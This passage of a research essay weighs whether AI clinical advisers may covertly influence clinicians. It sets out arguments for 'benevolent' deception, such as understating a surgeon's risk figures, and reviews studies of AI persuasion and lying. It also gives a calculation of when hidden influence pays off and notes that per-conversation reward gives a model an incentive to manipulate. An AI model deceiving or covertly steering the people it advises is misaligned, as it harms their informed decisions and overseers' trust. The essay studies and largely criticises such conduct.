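| Inflated confidence | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Deceptive about the system's certainty |
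| Selective statistic | If she can't easily find the missing figures | Disputed | If she overestimates the risk | Yes | Deceptive if her estimate gets worse |
| Frightening story | No | On a loose reading | If her fear exceeds the risk | Depends on the motive | Deceptive if her estimate gets worse |
| Default order | If she doesn't notice it | If she accepts it without thinking | No | Usually | No |
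| Easier regimen, recommended openly | No | No | No | No, if its purpose is to inform | No |
| Repeated warning | No | No | If she gives in against her judgement | Depends on the motive | No |

The accounts of manipulation disagree most about the default order. It steers the clinician towards the right treatment without giving her a false belief, but it may work only because she is busy and leaves the form unchanged.

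Some researchers combine the accounts, so that any form of trickery, pressure or bypassed reason counts as manipulation. Klenk objects that such a definition wrongly flags every case that any one of the accounts wrongly flags. It also groups together problems with different remedies. A label saying "this option is preselected" makes the default less hidden, but telling the clinician that an alert will keep interrupting her doesn't stop the interruptions.

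Developers don't have to wait for philosophers to agree. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature of an influence that prompts the charge of manipulation and asking whether that feature is a problem. Two features seem especially important for an AI adviser: whether the message misrepresents what the system knows, and whether the clinician could still reject the advice if she had a good reason. Inflated confidence misrepresents what the system knows and makes the advice harder to reject, while a visible default does neither as long as the clinician really can change it with one click.

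### An incentive is not yet manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four features that a definition of manipulation by AI systems might include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They look for incentives by diagramming the causes and effects in a training set-up. A system has an incentive to influence a person if some path runs from its actions, through that person, to its reward. If an adviser is rewarded for good outcomes, the path runs from its alert to the clinician's decision, then to the child's recovery and the reward. If the developer instead scores the advice against an expert's answer, no path to the reward passes through the clinician.

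An incentive to manipulate doesn't show that a system will do so. Training may be too short, the data too limited or the model too weak, or the model may learn another strategy that works well enough. This is consistent with the finding that the customer-service agents lied no more after training than before.

Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to mean that a system reliably acts on its incentives, without assuming that it has a mind. One test for intent is to vary whether the clinician's response affects the adviser's reward. If the adviser exaggerates only when it does, the exaggeration is probably a means to the reward.

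Covertness is difficult to measure, because people may be wrong about what influenced them, and asking whether they noticed something can prompt them to say yes. Harm is usually measured against what would have happened otherwise. A false figure that persuades a clinician not to give a child a useless drug can involve an incentive, intent and covertness, and still leave everyone healthier. It is then harmful only if misleading the clinician is itself a harm.

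### The case for benevolent manipulation

In *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation*, Swaminathan and Danks (2024) imagine a doctor who wants to perform new and interesting operations. An AI system helps her diagnose patients, and the developer rewards it when they reach the right diagnosis together. She tends to think patients are sicker than they are, so the system learns to describe them as less sick.

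An invented example shows why this works. Suppose an operation is justified when the chance that a patient needs it is above 50%, and the surgeon always adds 20 points to the system's figure. If the chance is 40% and the system reports it accurately, she treats it as 60% and performs an unjustified operation. If the system reports 20% instead, she treats the chance as 40% and does not operate.

Swaminathan and Danks prove that if some other output gets better results from this surgeon, the best strategy for working with an ideal partner is no longer the best one for working with her. They go too far in calling compensation inevitable. They prove only that it would improve results, and a given system may never discover it. Letting the system learn the surgeon's own goals would reduce the conflict, but they expect it to learn those goals imperfectly. It would also be a poor solution here, because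 the system would help her find excuses to operate.

The argument for letting the developer report a lower number is strong. The patient is the one who undergoes the operation, and the surgeon has no right to operate on someone who doesn't need it, so the lower number only stops the surgeon from doing something she shouldn't do. Nor is it neutral for the developer to report the honest figure, because he knows that the surgeon will operate if she is told 40%. Swaminathan and Danks add that, in many fields, other ways of reducing people's biases have proved ineffective. If honest figures lead to needless operations and a lower number would prevent them, the developer needs a very good reason to prefer honesty.

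Paternalism means restricting someone's choices for their own good, but here the surgeon is deceived for her patient's benefit, so the term doesn't fit. The usual objection to paternalism, that adults may make their own mistakes, is weak when someone else suffers from those mistakes.

Most philosophers also accept that manipulation is sometimes right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. In another example, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The manipulation seems to support her autonomy more than it undermines it. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a manipulative technology reduces autonomy needs evidence.

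Defenders of nudges add that some influence is unavoidable. A form has to open with something selected, and a surgeon has to hear either the survival rate or the death rate first. This is the weakest part of their case, because it doesn't excuse influence that could have been avoided. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into people, and who uses this as cover to push a rival for a job out of the door.

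Swaminathan and Danks don't defend all compensation. They propose five conditions that together are enough to make it permissible:

1. There is good evidence that the person's particular values harm someone.
2. There is reason to believe that a reasonable person in the position of those harmed would consent if told in advance.
3. The shared goal matters much more morally than the person's own goal, and is achievable.
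4. The system compensates no more than the goal requires.
5. The system actively limits any bad effects.

They add that nobody should deceive if the goal can be reached another way. The clinician with the coughing child would rarely meet the first condition, because her values are fine and she is mainly short of time. The councillor who wants to protect poor families from a threatening tax letter does not meet the third, since nobody has shown that the city's revenue matters much more than those families. The surgeon is the best case for compensation, so objections that succeed even there are especially damaging to the argument for it.

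### What can go wrong with the surgeon

The system may be wrong about why the surgeon revises its figures. Suppose she is unbiased, but in half of her patients she finds something on examination that raises the chance of needing surgery by 40 points. She adds 40 points for those patients and nothing for the rest, an average of 20. If the developer judges her decisions from written records that leave out these findings, she looks like a surgeon who exaggerates, and the system might learn to subtract 20 points from every patient's figure. It would then report 5% for a patient whose record suggests 25% but whose true chance is 65%. The surgeon would add her 40 points, reach 45%, and wrongly decide not to operate.

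This is also how compensation prevents warranted rejection. The surgeon still makes the final decision, but the system has already cancelled out her disagreement, so her decision no longer works as a check on the system.

Someone also has to decide which disagreements come from bias. Tarsney argues that telling benign deception from harmful deception requires controversial judgements about what is rational and good, and that deception is generally unnecessary where those judgements are uncontroversial. Allowing it would in practice mean training AI systems to promote the beliefs and values of their developers or regulators. In the surgeon's case, everyone can agree that a love of interesting operations is a bad reason to operate, so the hospital can act openly. It can audit her operations, require a second opinion or stop her from operating, all without having to change her values.

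Asking for consent is also difficult. Swaminathan and Danks admit that asking explicitly could undo the benefit, so they rely on what a reasonable person would agree to. Here that person is the patient, and most patients would probably agree to avoid a needless operation. But they might not agree to the other effects of the false 20%. It may go into the patient's record, where another doctor will read it literally, or the surgeon may repeat it when explaining the options, so that the patient makes her own decision using a number designed for her surgeon.

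Scale makes each of these problems worse. Tarsney notes that people tolerate mild deception from one another partly because they expect it and can adjust, and partly because no human is vastly better at it than everyone else. A colleague who privately understates risks to one reckless surgeon can watch what happens and stop. An AI system used in hundreds of hospitals distorts its advice using the same assumptions about every surgeon, and the surgeons have no experience of how it misleads.

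Swaminathan and Danks raise two further worries themselves. One is escalation, like that between Xu and Dean's judge and algorithm, in which a surgeon who keeps falling short of her goals adds more and more points to the system's figures. If she starts adding 40, the system has to show 0% for the patient whose true chance is 40%. If she adds 60, the system can't show a lower number, so she operates on that patient after all. She also operates on a patient whose true chance is 2%, because she turns the system's 0% into 60%. She did not operate on that patient when the system was honest and she added 20.

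The other worry is that the surgeon will find out about the compensation. It may not damage trust while it stays secret, but once she knows, she may ignore the system completely or look for ways around it. She may also disbelieve honest figures, including a true warning that a patient is unlikely to survive an operation. The discovery may harm other people who use the system too.

Many philosophers object to manipulation even when it causes no harm. On one common view, manipulation always counts against an action, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. On this view, an interrogator can be right to manipulate a terrorist, but should get the same answer honestly if he can. Sophie Gibert argues instead that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, raises the practical concern that people who routinely rely on persuasive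 systems may lose some of their capacity for independent judgement.

Benevolent manipulation can be right in a single emergency, with good evidence and no alternative, so these replies don't rule it out entirely. They are much stronger against building manipulation into an adviser, which repeats the deception in thousands of cases that nobody examines individually.

### Therapeutic privilege

Medicine has long experience with a permission of this kind, called therapeutic privilege, which let doctors withhold facts from a patient if they judged that hearing them would do harm. In *What to Tell Cancer Patients*, Oken (1961) found that 90% of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When Novack and colleagues (1979) used the same questionnaire for *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, 97% of doctors preferred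 to tell patients.

Courts narrowed the privilege as well. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), an American appeals court let doctors stay silent when disclosure would itself endanger the patient, but not merely because the truth might lead her to refuse a treatment they thought she needed.

The UK Supreme Court took a similar view in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). An obstetrician had not told a woman with diabetes that there was a 9–10% risk of her baby's shoulders getting stuck during birth. The doctor thought serious injury was very unlikely, and that women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was left with cerebral palsy. The court ruled that the doctor should have told the mother. It kept an exception for cases where the information would seriously damage a patient's health,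 but said that doctors must not use this exception to prevent a choice they consider unwise.

The obstetrician resembles an adviser that leaves out a fact because it correctly predicts that the fact would change the decision. Like the doctors who hid cancer diagnoses, she probably meant well. But patients couldn't object to something they didn't know about, so doctors had little chance of learning that they were wrong about what patients wanted. A developer who secretly adjusts an adviser's figures also has little chance of learning about such a mistake from users.

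The comparison has limits because patients have a special claim to information about their own bodies, and a surgeon who wants to operate on them has no such claim. Experience in medicine is therefore a stronger argument against deceiving patients than against deceiving their doctors.

### What companies and the law forbid

Anthropic's constitution, which the company published in January 2026 to describe the values it wants its Claude models to have, rules out almost all covert influence. It treats honesty as nearly absolute and does not permit white lies or false impressions created by technically true statements or selective framing. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and may not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's rational agency. As a test, the constitution suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude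 is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

The constitution makes no exception for manipulation that leads to good results. An adviser that followed it could not inflate its confidence, use the misleading statistic or understate the surgeon's figures, even to save a patient from an operation. The adviser could tell the story of the allergic child if it also made clear how rare such reactions are.

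OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec (2025), says that the assistant must never steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, including through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. This rule might not cover the surgeon's case, because the agenda belongs to the hospital. But another rule says that by default the assistant should not mislead users by saying untrue things or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. That would rule out both the false 20% and the selective statistic.

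The Model Spec lets users override the honesty rule by explicit instruction. For example, a user could ask the assistant to exaggerate the benefits of exercise to get her out of bed. Unlike the surgeon, she would have actually consented to the beneficial manipulation.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause someone significant harm. According to the Act's introductory text, the provider need not have intended the harm.

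Because of this threshold, Article 5 does not prohibit most beneficial covert influence. The surgeon's system deceives her and changes her decision, but the prohibition doesn't apply if patients only gain from it. It could apply if the system's theory about her were wrong and patients went without operations they needed, so a developer who relies on the benefits of deception to stay within the law has to be right about them.

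The company documents are stricter, but they describe intended behaviour, which training may fail to produce. They also cover only what each company's own models do, not what happens to an answer afterwards. A software supplier could take an honest estimate of 80% from either company's model and show the clinician 97%. The model would have followed its rules, and Article 5 would not forbid the display unless significant harm was reasonably likely.

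## Whether covert influence works better than open argument

A developer gains from breaking these rules only if covert influence gets people to follow good advice more often than open argument does. Measuring this would require giving two groups the same correct advice, using open argument with one and covert influence with the other, and comparing how many people in each group acted on it. Few experiments come close to this design. Most compare a manipulative adviser with a neutral one or with no adviser at all, so they can show that influence works without showing that hiding it helps.

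### Facts and psychological tactics

The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that models change minds mainly by supplying information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. They measured how much a conversation with a model changed people's agreement with a political statement, on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with people who had no such conversation.

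Hackenburg and colleagues compared strategies for persuading people with AI models. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6, the most of any strategy. Two techniques from political campaigning did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive: moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws on personal experience. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion.

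Many of those claims were false. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made claims that were 62% accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also trained a program to pick the reply most likely to persuade from at least a dozen options. The program made small and large open models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

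The false claims may not be what persuaded people. A large Llama model told to make information up was no more persuasive than the same model told to use facts. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. If errors are mostly a by-product of making many claims, a developer who rewards persuasion could end up with a less honest adviser even though dishonesty does not make it more persuasive.

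Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

### What lying adds when the adviser is right

An outcome-optimised adviser usually has the truth on its side, which the prosecutors in the trial game often did not. Experiments on conspiracy theories are a closer comparison. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person's own reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. This surprised many psychologists, who had thought that such beliefs resist facts because they meet emotional needs.

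A follow-up, *Just the facts*, tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people. The effect persisted when the AI was brief, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) then tested what happens when the AI is allowed to lie. Their 3,996 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI argued for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false, so the AI arguing against them was like an adviser who is right. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

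| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing against | Change in belief, arguing for | False claims, arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to lie | −12.1 points | 11.8% | +13.6 points | 26.5% |
| Standard, free to lie | −12.9 points | 4.5% | +11.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only true claims | −11.0 points | 4.0% | +4.6 points | 5.9% |

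Barring the AI from lying reduced its effect by about two-thirds when it was wrong and by almost nothing when it was right. The small differences in the second column could easily be due to chance. The rows come from separate groups of people, so comparing them is less reliable than a single randomised experiment, and the standard model hardly lied when arguing against a theory even though it was free to. The first row is more informative, because the AI made almost three times as many false claims in it as in the last row and still had about the same effect.

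Costello and colleagues also tested newer models that were free to invent evidence. Among the three that usually followed instructions to promote conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest share of false claims (41%) and raised belief the most, by 23 points. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share (89%) and raised belief the least, by 16 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

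Conspiracy theories are a favourable case for honesty, because there is plenty of evidence against most of them. The clinician's alert system has only an estimate that this child's infection is 80% likely to be viral, and no further facts to make that estimate more convincing. For advice of this kind, Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments with inflated confidence are still the best evidence from human subjects that distorted advice can work better than honest advice. That evidence applies where the adviser's judgement is better than the person's and the adviser can't show why.

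An adviser can also mislead without lying. The AI limited to true claims still raised belief in conspiracies by 4.6 points. It did this partly by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context, much as the alert about a doubled risk of a rash does.

### Manipulative advisers and people's choices

All these results concern opinions. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to choose between options in imaginary situations, such as which product to buy or how to handle a conflict. One group talked to an AI that tried to help them, another to an AI that secretly tried to steer them to a harmful option, and a third to an AI that had the same hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

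In financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of cases after talking to the helpful AI (the paper's abstract gives 35.8%). The figure was 61.4% when the AI had a hidden aim and 59.6% when the tactics were added. In emotional decisions, the three figures were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. Giving the AI a hidden aim greatly increased switching, and adding the tactics did not raise it further. But the helpful AI was not arguing for the harmful options, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase came from hiding the aim and how much from pursuing it.

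*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did when they believed small amounts of real money were at stake. The Google DeepMind study covered 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some read one-sided information cards about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Others discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them to take one side. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear and false urgency, and told the other not to deceive anyone.

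In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's messages contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's. The researchers then offered people two actions in each area, including signing a petition, investing part of a bonus and giving up part of it for a trial of the supplement. Talking to the AI made people more likely to sign the petition and to invest than reading the cards did. The manipulative version was no better than the other version at getting people to do either, and there were no significant differences for the remaining four actions.

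Manipulation did have some effect on beliefs, strengthening more people's views about the investment and reversing more people's preference between supplements. But in the policy conversations, people who heard appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to be persuaded by the AI. These are correlations, and the AI may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade someone.

Akbulut and colleagues gave both versions a hidden goal, so they tested the effect of manipulative tactics but not of secrecy. An adviser that announced its goal and argued for it might have done better or worse than either version.

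Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, collected 1,035 advice conversations with GPT-4o, some of which had a hidden aim. Scores from existing tools for detecting manipulation had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. Either the manipulative tactics had little effect on beliefs, or the tools failed to detect the tactics that had an effect.

Website design offers stronger evidence that hidden tricks can change what people do. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Luguri and Strahilevitz in which subtle design tricks more than doubled the chance that people signed up for a dubious service. People often failed to notice these tricks, whereas aggressive ones provoked a backlash. A company selling something people have little reason to want would sell less by telling the truth, so it has much more to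 gain from trickery than an adviser with good advice.

### From opinions to actions

A change in opinion is a poor predictor of a change in behaviour. People found the chatbot that Maier and colleagues tested far more convincing than human advisers, but it did not change their donations. The chatbot was not instructed to persuade, so the result shows only that sounding convincing is not enough to change behaviour.

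In the last of the conspiracy experiments, changes in what people would post also differed from changes in what they believed. Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post before and after the conversation and to say how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After it argued for a theory, that share rose by at most nine points, depending on the model, although beliefs had moved about as far in both directions. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately half believe. But they knew that nobody would publish the posts, so their answers show only what they intended to do. Participants in the 2024 study who said they were more willing to challenge other believers, as MIT Sloan reports, were also stating intentions.

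The evidence has a large gap for clinics, because none of these experiments measured whether a professional changed a real decision, such as a prescription, after covert rather than open advice.

### Telling people about the influence

If influence works just as well when people know about it, secrecy adds little. In *Just the facts*, the researchers told some participants that the AI aimed to change their minds, and belief in the conspiracy theory still fell. Such conversations also seem to work whether or not people know they are talking to a machine, according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*.

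Labelling a message as AI-written can still affect how people rate it. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) cites a study in which people often found AI-written messages encouraging vaccination more persuasive than human-written ones, except when a label said that AI had written them. The study measured people's opinions of the messages, so it can't show whether the label would have reduced vaccinations.

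Disclosure has a much larger effect on manipulative advice. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective. Half of the conditions used an ordinary chat. In the other half, the screen labelled manipulative messages as they arrived, highlighted the wording, and explained the tactic and the incentive behind it. People who saw these labels moved 78% less towards the AI's objective. They also thought the AI less reliable and its advice harder to act on.

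Together, these experiments suggest that evidence still persuades people who know why it is being presented, while manipulation depends heavily on people not knowing the aim behind it. But the disclosures were very different. One simply stated that the AI wanted to change people's minds. The other was a running commentary that described the AI as manipulative and explained the harm it might do, which is itself an argument against taking the advice. A fairer comparison would add the same kind of commentary to an honest adviser's advice, accurately describing the adviser's aims and methods, and measure how much influence the adviser lost.

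A simple warning does not always protect people either. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who learned of an adviser's bias still gave the biased advice too much weight, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

### Backlash against open advice

When people feel that open advice restricts their freedom to choose, they may defend that freedom by doing the opposite, a response psychologists call reactance. Covert influence avoids this problem. In *Reactance to Recommendations*, Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004) showed students descriptions of four granola bars, then gave them a recommendation they hadn't asked for.

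When a health magazine recommended one of the two best bars, 70.6% of students chose it, compared with 92.9% when the magazine recommended against it. The same recommendations from a stranger at a shopping-mall taste test made no difference, with about 60% choosing the bar either way. The students resisted only the expert's advice, which is a problem for an adviser that hopes its expertise will persuade people.

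In a second experiment, the magazine's warning had opposite effects depending on whether the choice was real. Among students who thought they might receive the bar they picked, 95.0% chose the one the magazine had warned against, while only 44.4% of those who expected a random bar did. In a third and a fourth experiment, the backlash came mostly from people who generally dislike being told what to do. When the choice was between cars, 92% of this group chose the model that an expert magazine had advised against, compared with about half of the others.

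The groups were small, often fewer than 25 students, and every student received some recommendation, so it isn't clear what they would have chosen without one. Later research is consistent with their results, though. *The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes* found that people considered unsolicited advice less useful and were less likely to act on it. Zemack-Rugar, Moore and Fitzsimons (2017) found that pushy advertisements ("Call now") annoyed a brand's most committed customers more than its casual ones.

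A red alert that contradicts a prescription the clinician has just typed is much like the magazine's warning. She didn't ask for it, she has already made up her mind, and the choice is real. A default order that leaves out the antibiotic without telling her gives her nothing to resist, which is probably the best practical argument for covert influence.

The backlash against the magazine's advice is weaker evidence for covert influence than it seems, because the magazine gave a verdict without reasons. The believers in conspiracy theories also heard an uninvited challenge to something they cared about, but they moved towards the evidence. Fitzsimons and Lehmann suggest that an adviser might meet less resistance if it gave the specific facts behind its recommendation, though they doubt this would always work. They also tested only advice given after people had formed a preference. The backlash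 may therefore be a reason to change when open advice is given and what it says before concluding that the advice has to be hidden.

### The price of discovery

Covert influence can improve a single decision and still be a bad policy for an adviser that people use every day. Suppose the system advises the clinician on 100 patients a month. As before, the system is right 90% of the time and she is right 70% of the time, so each recommendation she follows adds 0.2 right decisions on average. With honest advice, she follows half of the recommendations, which adds 10 right decisions a month. Covert influence raises her adherence to 80%, which adds 16. If she discovers it, she follows only 20% from then on, which adds 4 a month.

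A month of covert influence therefore gains 6 right decisions. If she finds out, it costs 6 in every later month. Covert influence pays only when

gain this month > *d* × *M* × loss in each later month,

where *d* is the chance that she discovers it that month and *M* is the number of further months she is expected to use the system. If *M* is 24, discovery costs 144 right decisions, so the gamble pays only if *d* is below 6 ÷ 144, or 4.2%. The same threshold applies if the developer faces the choice every month, provided that the chance of her giving up the system for other reasons stays constant.

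| Adherence after discovery | Threshold with 6 months left | With 24 months left | With 60 months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 4.2% | 1.7% |
| 0% | 10% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

These thresholds apply only if honest advice can't raise her adherence above 50%. If good open argument would raise it to 70%, covert influence gains only 2 right decisions a month and puts 10 at risk. With 24 months left, it yields a net gain only if the monthly chance of discovery is below 0.8%.

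Sabour and colleagues give a rough idea of how often people notice manipulation. In financial decisions, 13.2% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the AI had a hidden aim, and 28.9% did when it also used psychological tactics. In emotional decisions, the figures were 8.1% and 9.7%. The groups had only about 40 people each, and participants who suspected a motive had not necessarily discovered it. Still, the tactics roughly doubled suspicion in financial decisions without changing more choices, so even a manipulator would have little reason to use them. But those AIs were recommending harmful options. A distortion that supports good advice may be much harder to notice, because the patient gets better and nobody looks into it.

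How far adherence falls after discovery is also uncertain. The labels that Smith and colleagues tested cut the AI's influence by 78%. If adherence fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 80% to about 18%, close to the example. But a result from Costello and colleagues suggests a smaller drop. After the AI had promoted a conspiracy theory, they told participants that it had misled them, and another copy of the model then corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to below its starting level. People who had just learned that an AI had deceived them could still be persuaded by one, at least when the researchers vouched for the correction. Both experiments measured beliefs within a single session, and a clinician who has been deceived may be less willing to trust the next 1,000 alerts.

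Discovery becomes more likely as more people use the system. If 50 clinicians use it and each has a 1% chance of noticing in a given month, the chance that at least one notices is 39%. If that clinician tells the others and they react the same way, the gains and losses both grow fiftyfold, so the threshold stays at 4.2%, far below the 39% risk of discovery.

Covert influence would still work better than open argument when the relationship is about to end, as with a tourist who asks for medical advice once, or when people soon forgive or have no other adviser to turn to. It would also work better on someone who ignores nearly all honest advice, because discovery would reduce adherence only slightly below what honest advice achieves. If a clinician follows 10% of honest recommendations and would follow 80% under covert influence, the developer could accept a 29% chance of discovery each month,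 even if the clinician ignored the system completely afterwards.

The calculation also assumes that whoever chooses the method bears the later losses from it. A model trained on the result of one conversation at a time does not, because its reward is settled before anyone discovers the covert influence. For that model *M* is zero, so any covert method that increases adherence even slightly raises its reward.

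## Open strategies that raise adoption

Covert influence is worth its risks only where open methods work much less well. Implementation scientists call a deliberate method of increasing the use of a proven practice an implementation strategy. They have tested open strategies in hundreds of randomised trials, mostly on doctors. The common ones typically raise the share of patients who receive recommended care by three to eleven percentage points.

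### Audit and feedback

In audit and feedback, someone measures how often a clinician follows a recommendation and shows her the result, usually next to a target or her colleagues' results. This helps when she doesn't know her record. A clinician who believes she rarely prescribes needless antibiotics has no reason to change until she sees how often she does. Unlike an alert, feedback usually reaches her when no patient is waiting.

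*Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 292 studies for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. In the 177 studies that compared feedback with no feedback, the median gain in recommended practice was 2.7 percentage points, and the middle half of results fell between 0.0 and 8.6. The weighted mean was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2).

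The two figures differ partly because a few large successes raise a mean but not a median. If five practices improve by 0, 1, 3, 8 and 20 points, the median is 3 and the mean is 6.4. The reviewers also took the median over 558 separate outcomes, so a small trial that tracked ten practices could count ten times as much as a large trial that tracked one. For the mean, they adjusted for this and gave more weight to trials with more information. A hospital that starts giving feedback on one practice should expect an improvement closer to the median. About a quarter of the outcomes did not improve.

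Feedback worked better when it showed clinicians their own figures instead of their team's, compared them with top performers or a benchmark, and came with a plan for improving. It also helped if a respected colleague they already knew was involved. Comparing clinicians with the average of their peers made no significant difference, perhaps because about half of them learn they are already doing better than most. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which surprised the reviewers. But these findings come from comparing different trials, and researchers may have repeated the feedback when the problem was harder. Trials that directly compared kinds of feedback support including a peer comparison and pointing out which clinical problems matter most.

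Two trials described in *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* (Ivers and Foy, 2025) show how much the effect of feedback depends on what it targets. In West Yorkshire, a trial in 144 general practices combined feedback with educational visits and computer support. This cut high-risk prescribing from 7.2% to 5.2% but did not improve diabetes control, which also depends on what patients do. The other trial took place in 25 hospitals in rural China, where most children with colds and similar infections received antibiotics. Hospitals in the intervention group required doctors among the top 10% of prescribers to explain themselves at a monthly meeting, and also taught parents about antibiotics. Prescribing in these hospitals fell from 82% to 40%, compared with a fall from 75% to 70% in the other hospitals.

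Feedback can be completely open, since the clinician can see the figures, where they came from and what they are for. She may still have good reason to reject them. Ivers and Foy list "my patients are different" as a common reaction, and sometimes it is true. If the audit data don't show which children had crackles in their chests, her justified prescriptions count against her. Feedback can also lead people to improve the figures instead of the care, as some doctors who perform endoscopies did.

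### Visits and respected colleagues

Some clinicians don't know the evidence or doubt it, and a chart of their own prescriptions won't change that. In an educational outreach visit, a trained person, often a pharmacist or doctor, visits the clinic to discuss the evidence and the clinician's objections. Cochrane's *Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients* (2007) found that these visits raised compliance with recommended practice by a median of 5.6 percentage points, with the middle half of results between 3.0 and 9.0. The median gain for prescribing alone was 4.8 points.

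*Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* (Rome, Dancel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed later studies and found a median gain of 4.0 points in the 36 most reliable ones. Most of these combined visits with something else, so the visits alone may have achieved less. The results varied widely. Use of a drug that prevents heavy bleeding rose by 67.5 points in a trial that trained birth attendants in Argentina and Uruguay to give it. Visits to Norwegian general practitioners cut antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections by only 2.8 points.

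Outreach visits use a method borrowed from pharmaceutical sales representatives. A university's visitor and a drug company's visitor may both listen carefully and tailor what they say, but only the drug company's visitor gains from selling an expensive drug. The university's visitor loses nothing by saying who pays her, and a clinician may trust her more for it.

Advice can also come from a local opinion leader, a colleague whom other clinicians already trust and who agrees to promote a practice. This may ease clinicians' doubts about the evidence and their feeling that none of their colleagues work that way. Cochrane's *Are local opinion leaders effective in promoting best practice of healthcare professionals* (2019) found a median gain of 10.8 points across 18 studies. Few of the studies described what the leaders did, so the result is hard to copy. The method should still work when disclosed,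 as long as the leader believes the advice. If a company secretly pays her to give it, her colleagues are misled into thinking they are relying on her own judgement.

### Reminders and decision support

A clinician who knows and accepts the advice may still forget it. In the trials covered by Cochrane's *The effect of automatically generated reminders delivered to providers on paper* (2017), a computer printed a reminder for the doctor, such as a list of the screening tests a patient was due. The median gain was 11.0 points when reminders were the only strategy, but 4.0 points when researchers added them to another strategy, such as training or feedback. The gain was probably smaller because the other strategy had already helped some of the patients who would have benefited from a reminder.

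On-screen decision support can also raise adoption, and it can supply facts the clinician lacks. In *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) pooled 122 trials with 1.2 million patients. The systems raised the share of patients receiving the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical comparison group, 39.4% of patients received that care, so even with decision support more than half typically did not.

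Health improved even less, by a median of 0.3 points in the 30 trials that reported results such as reaching a target blood pressure. *Clinical Decision Support and Cardiometabolic Medication Adherence* (O'Connor, Haapala and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a trial with 5,421 adults. Software identified patients who weren't taking their medicines and alerted their clinicians, and pharmacists contacted some of the patients. More patients took their blood pressure drugs, but their blood pressure was no better controlled.

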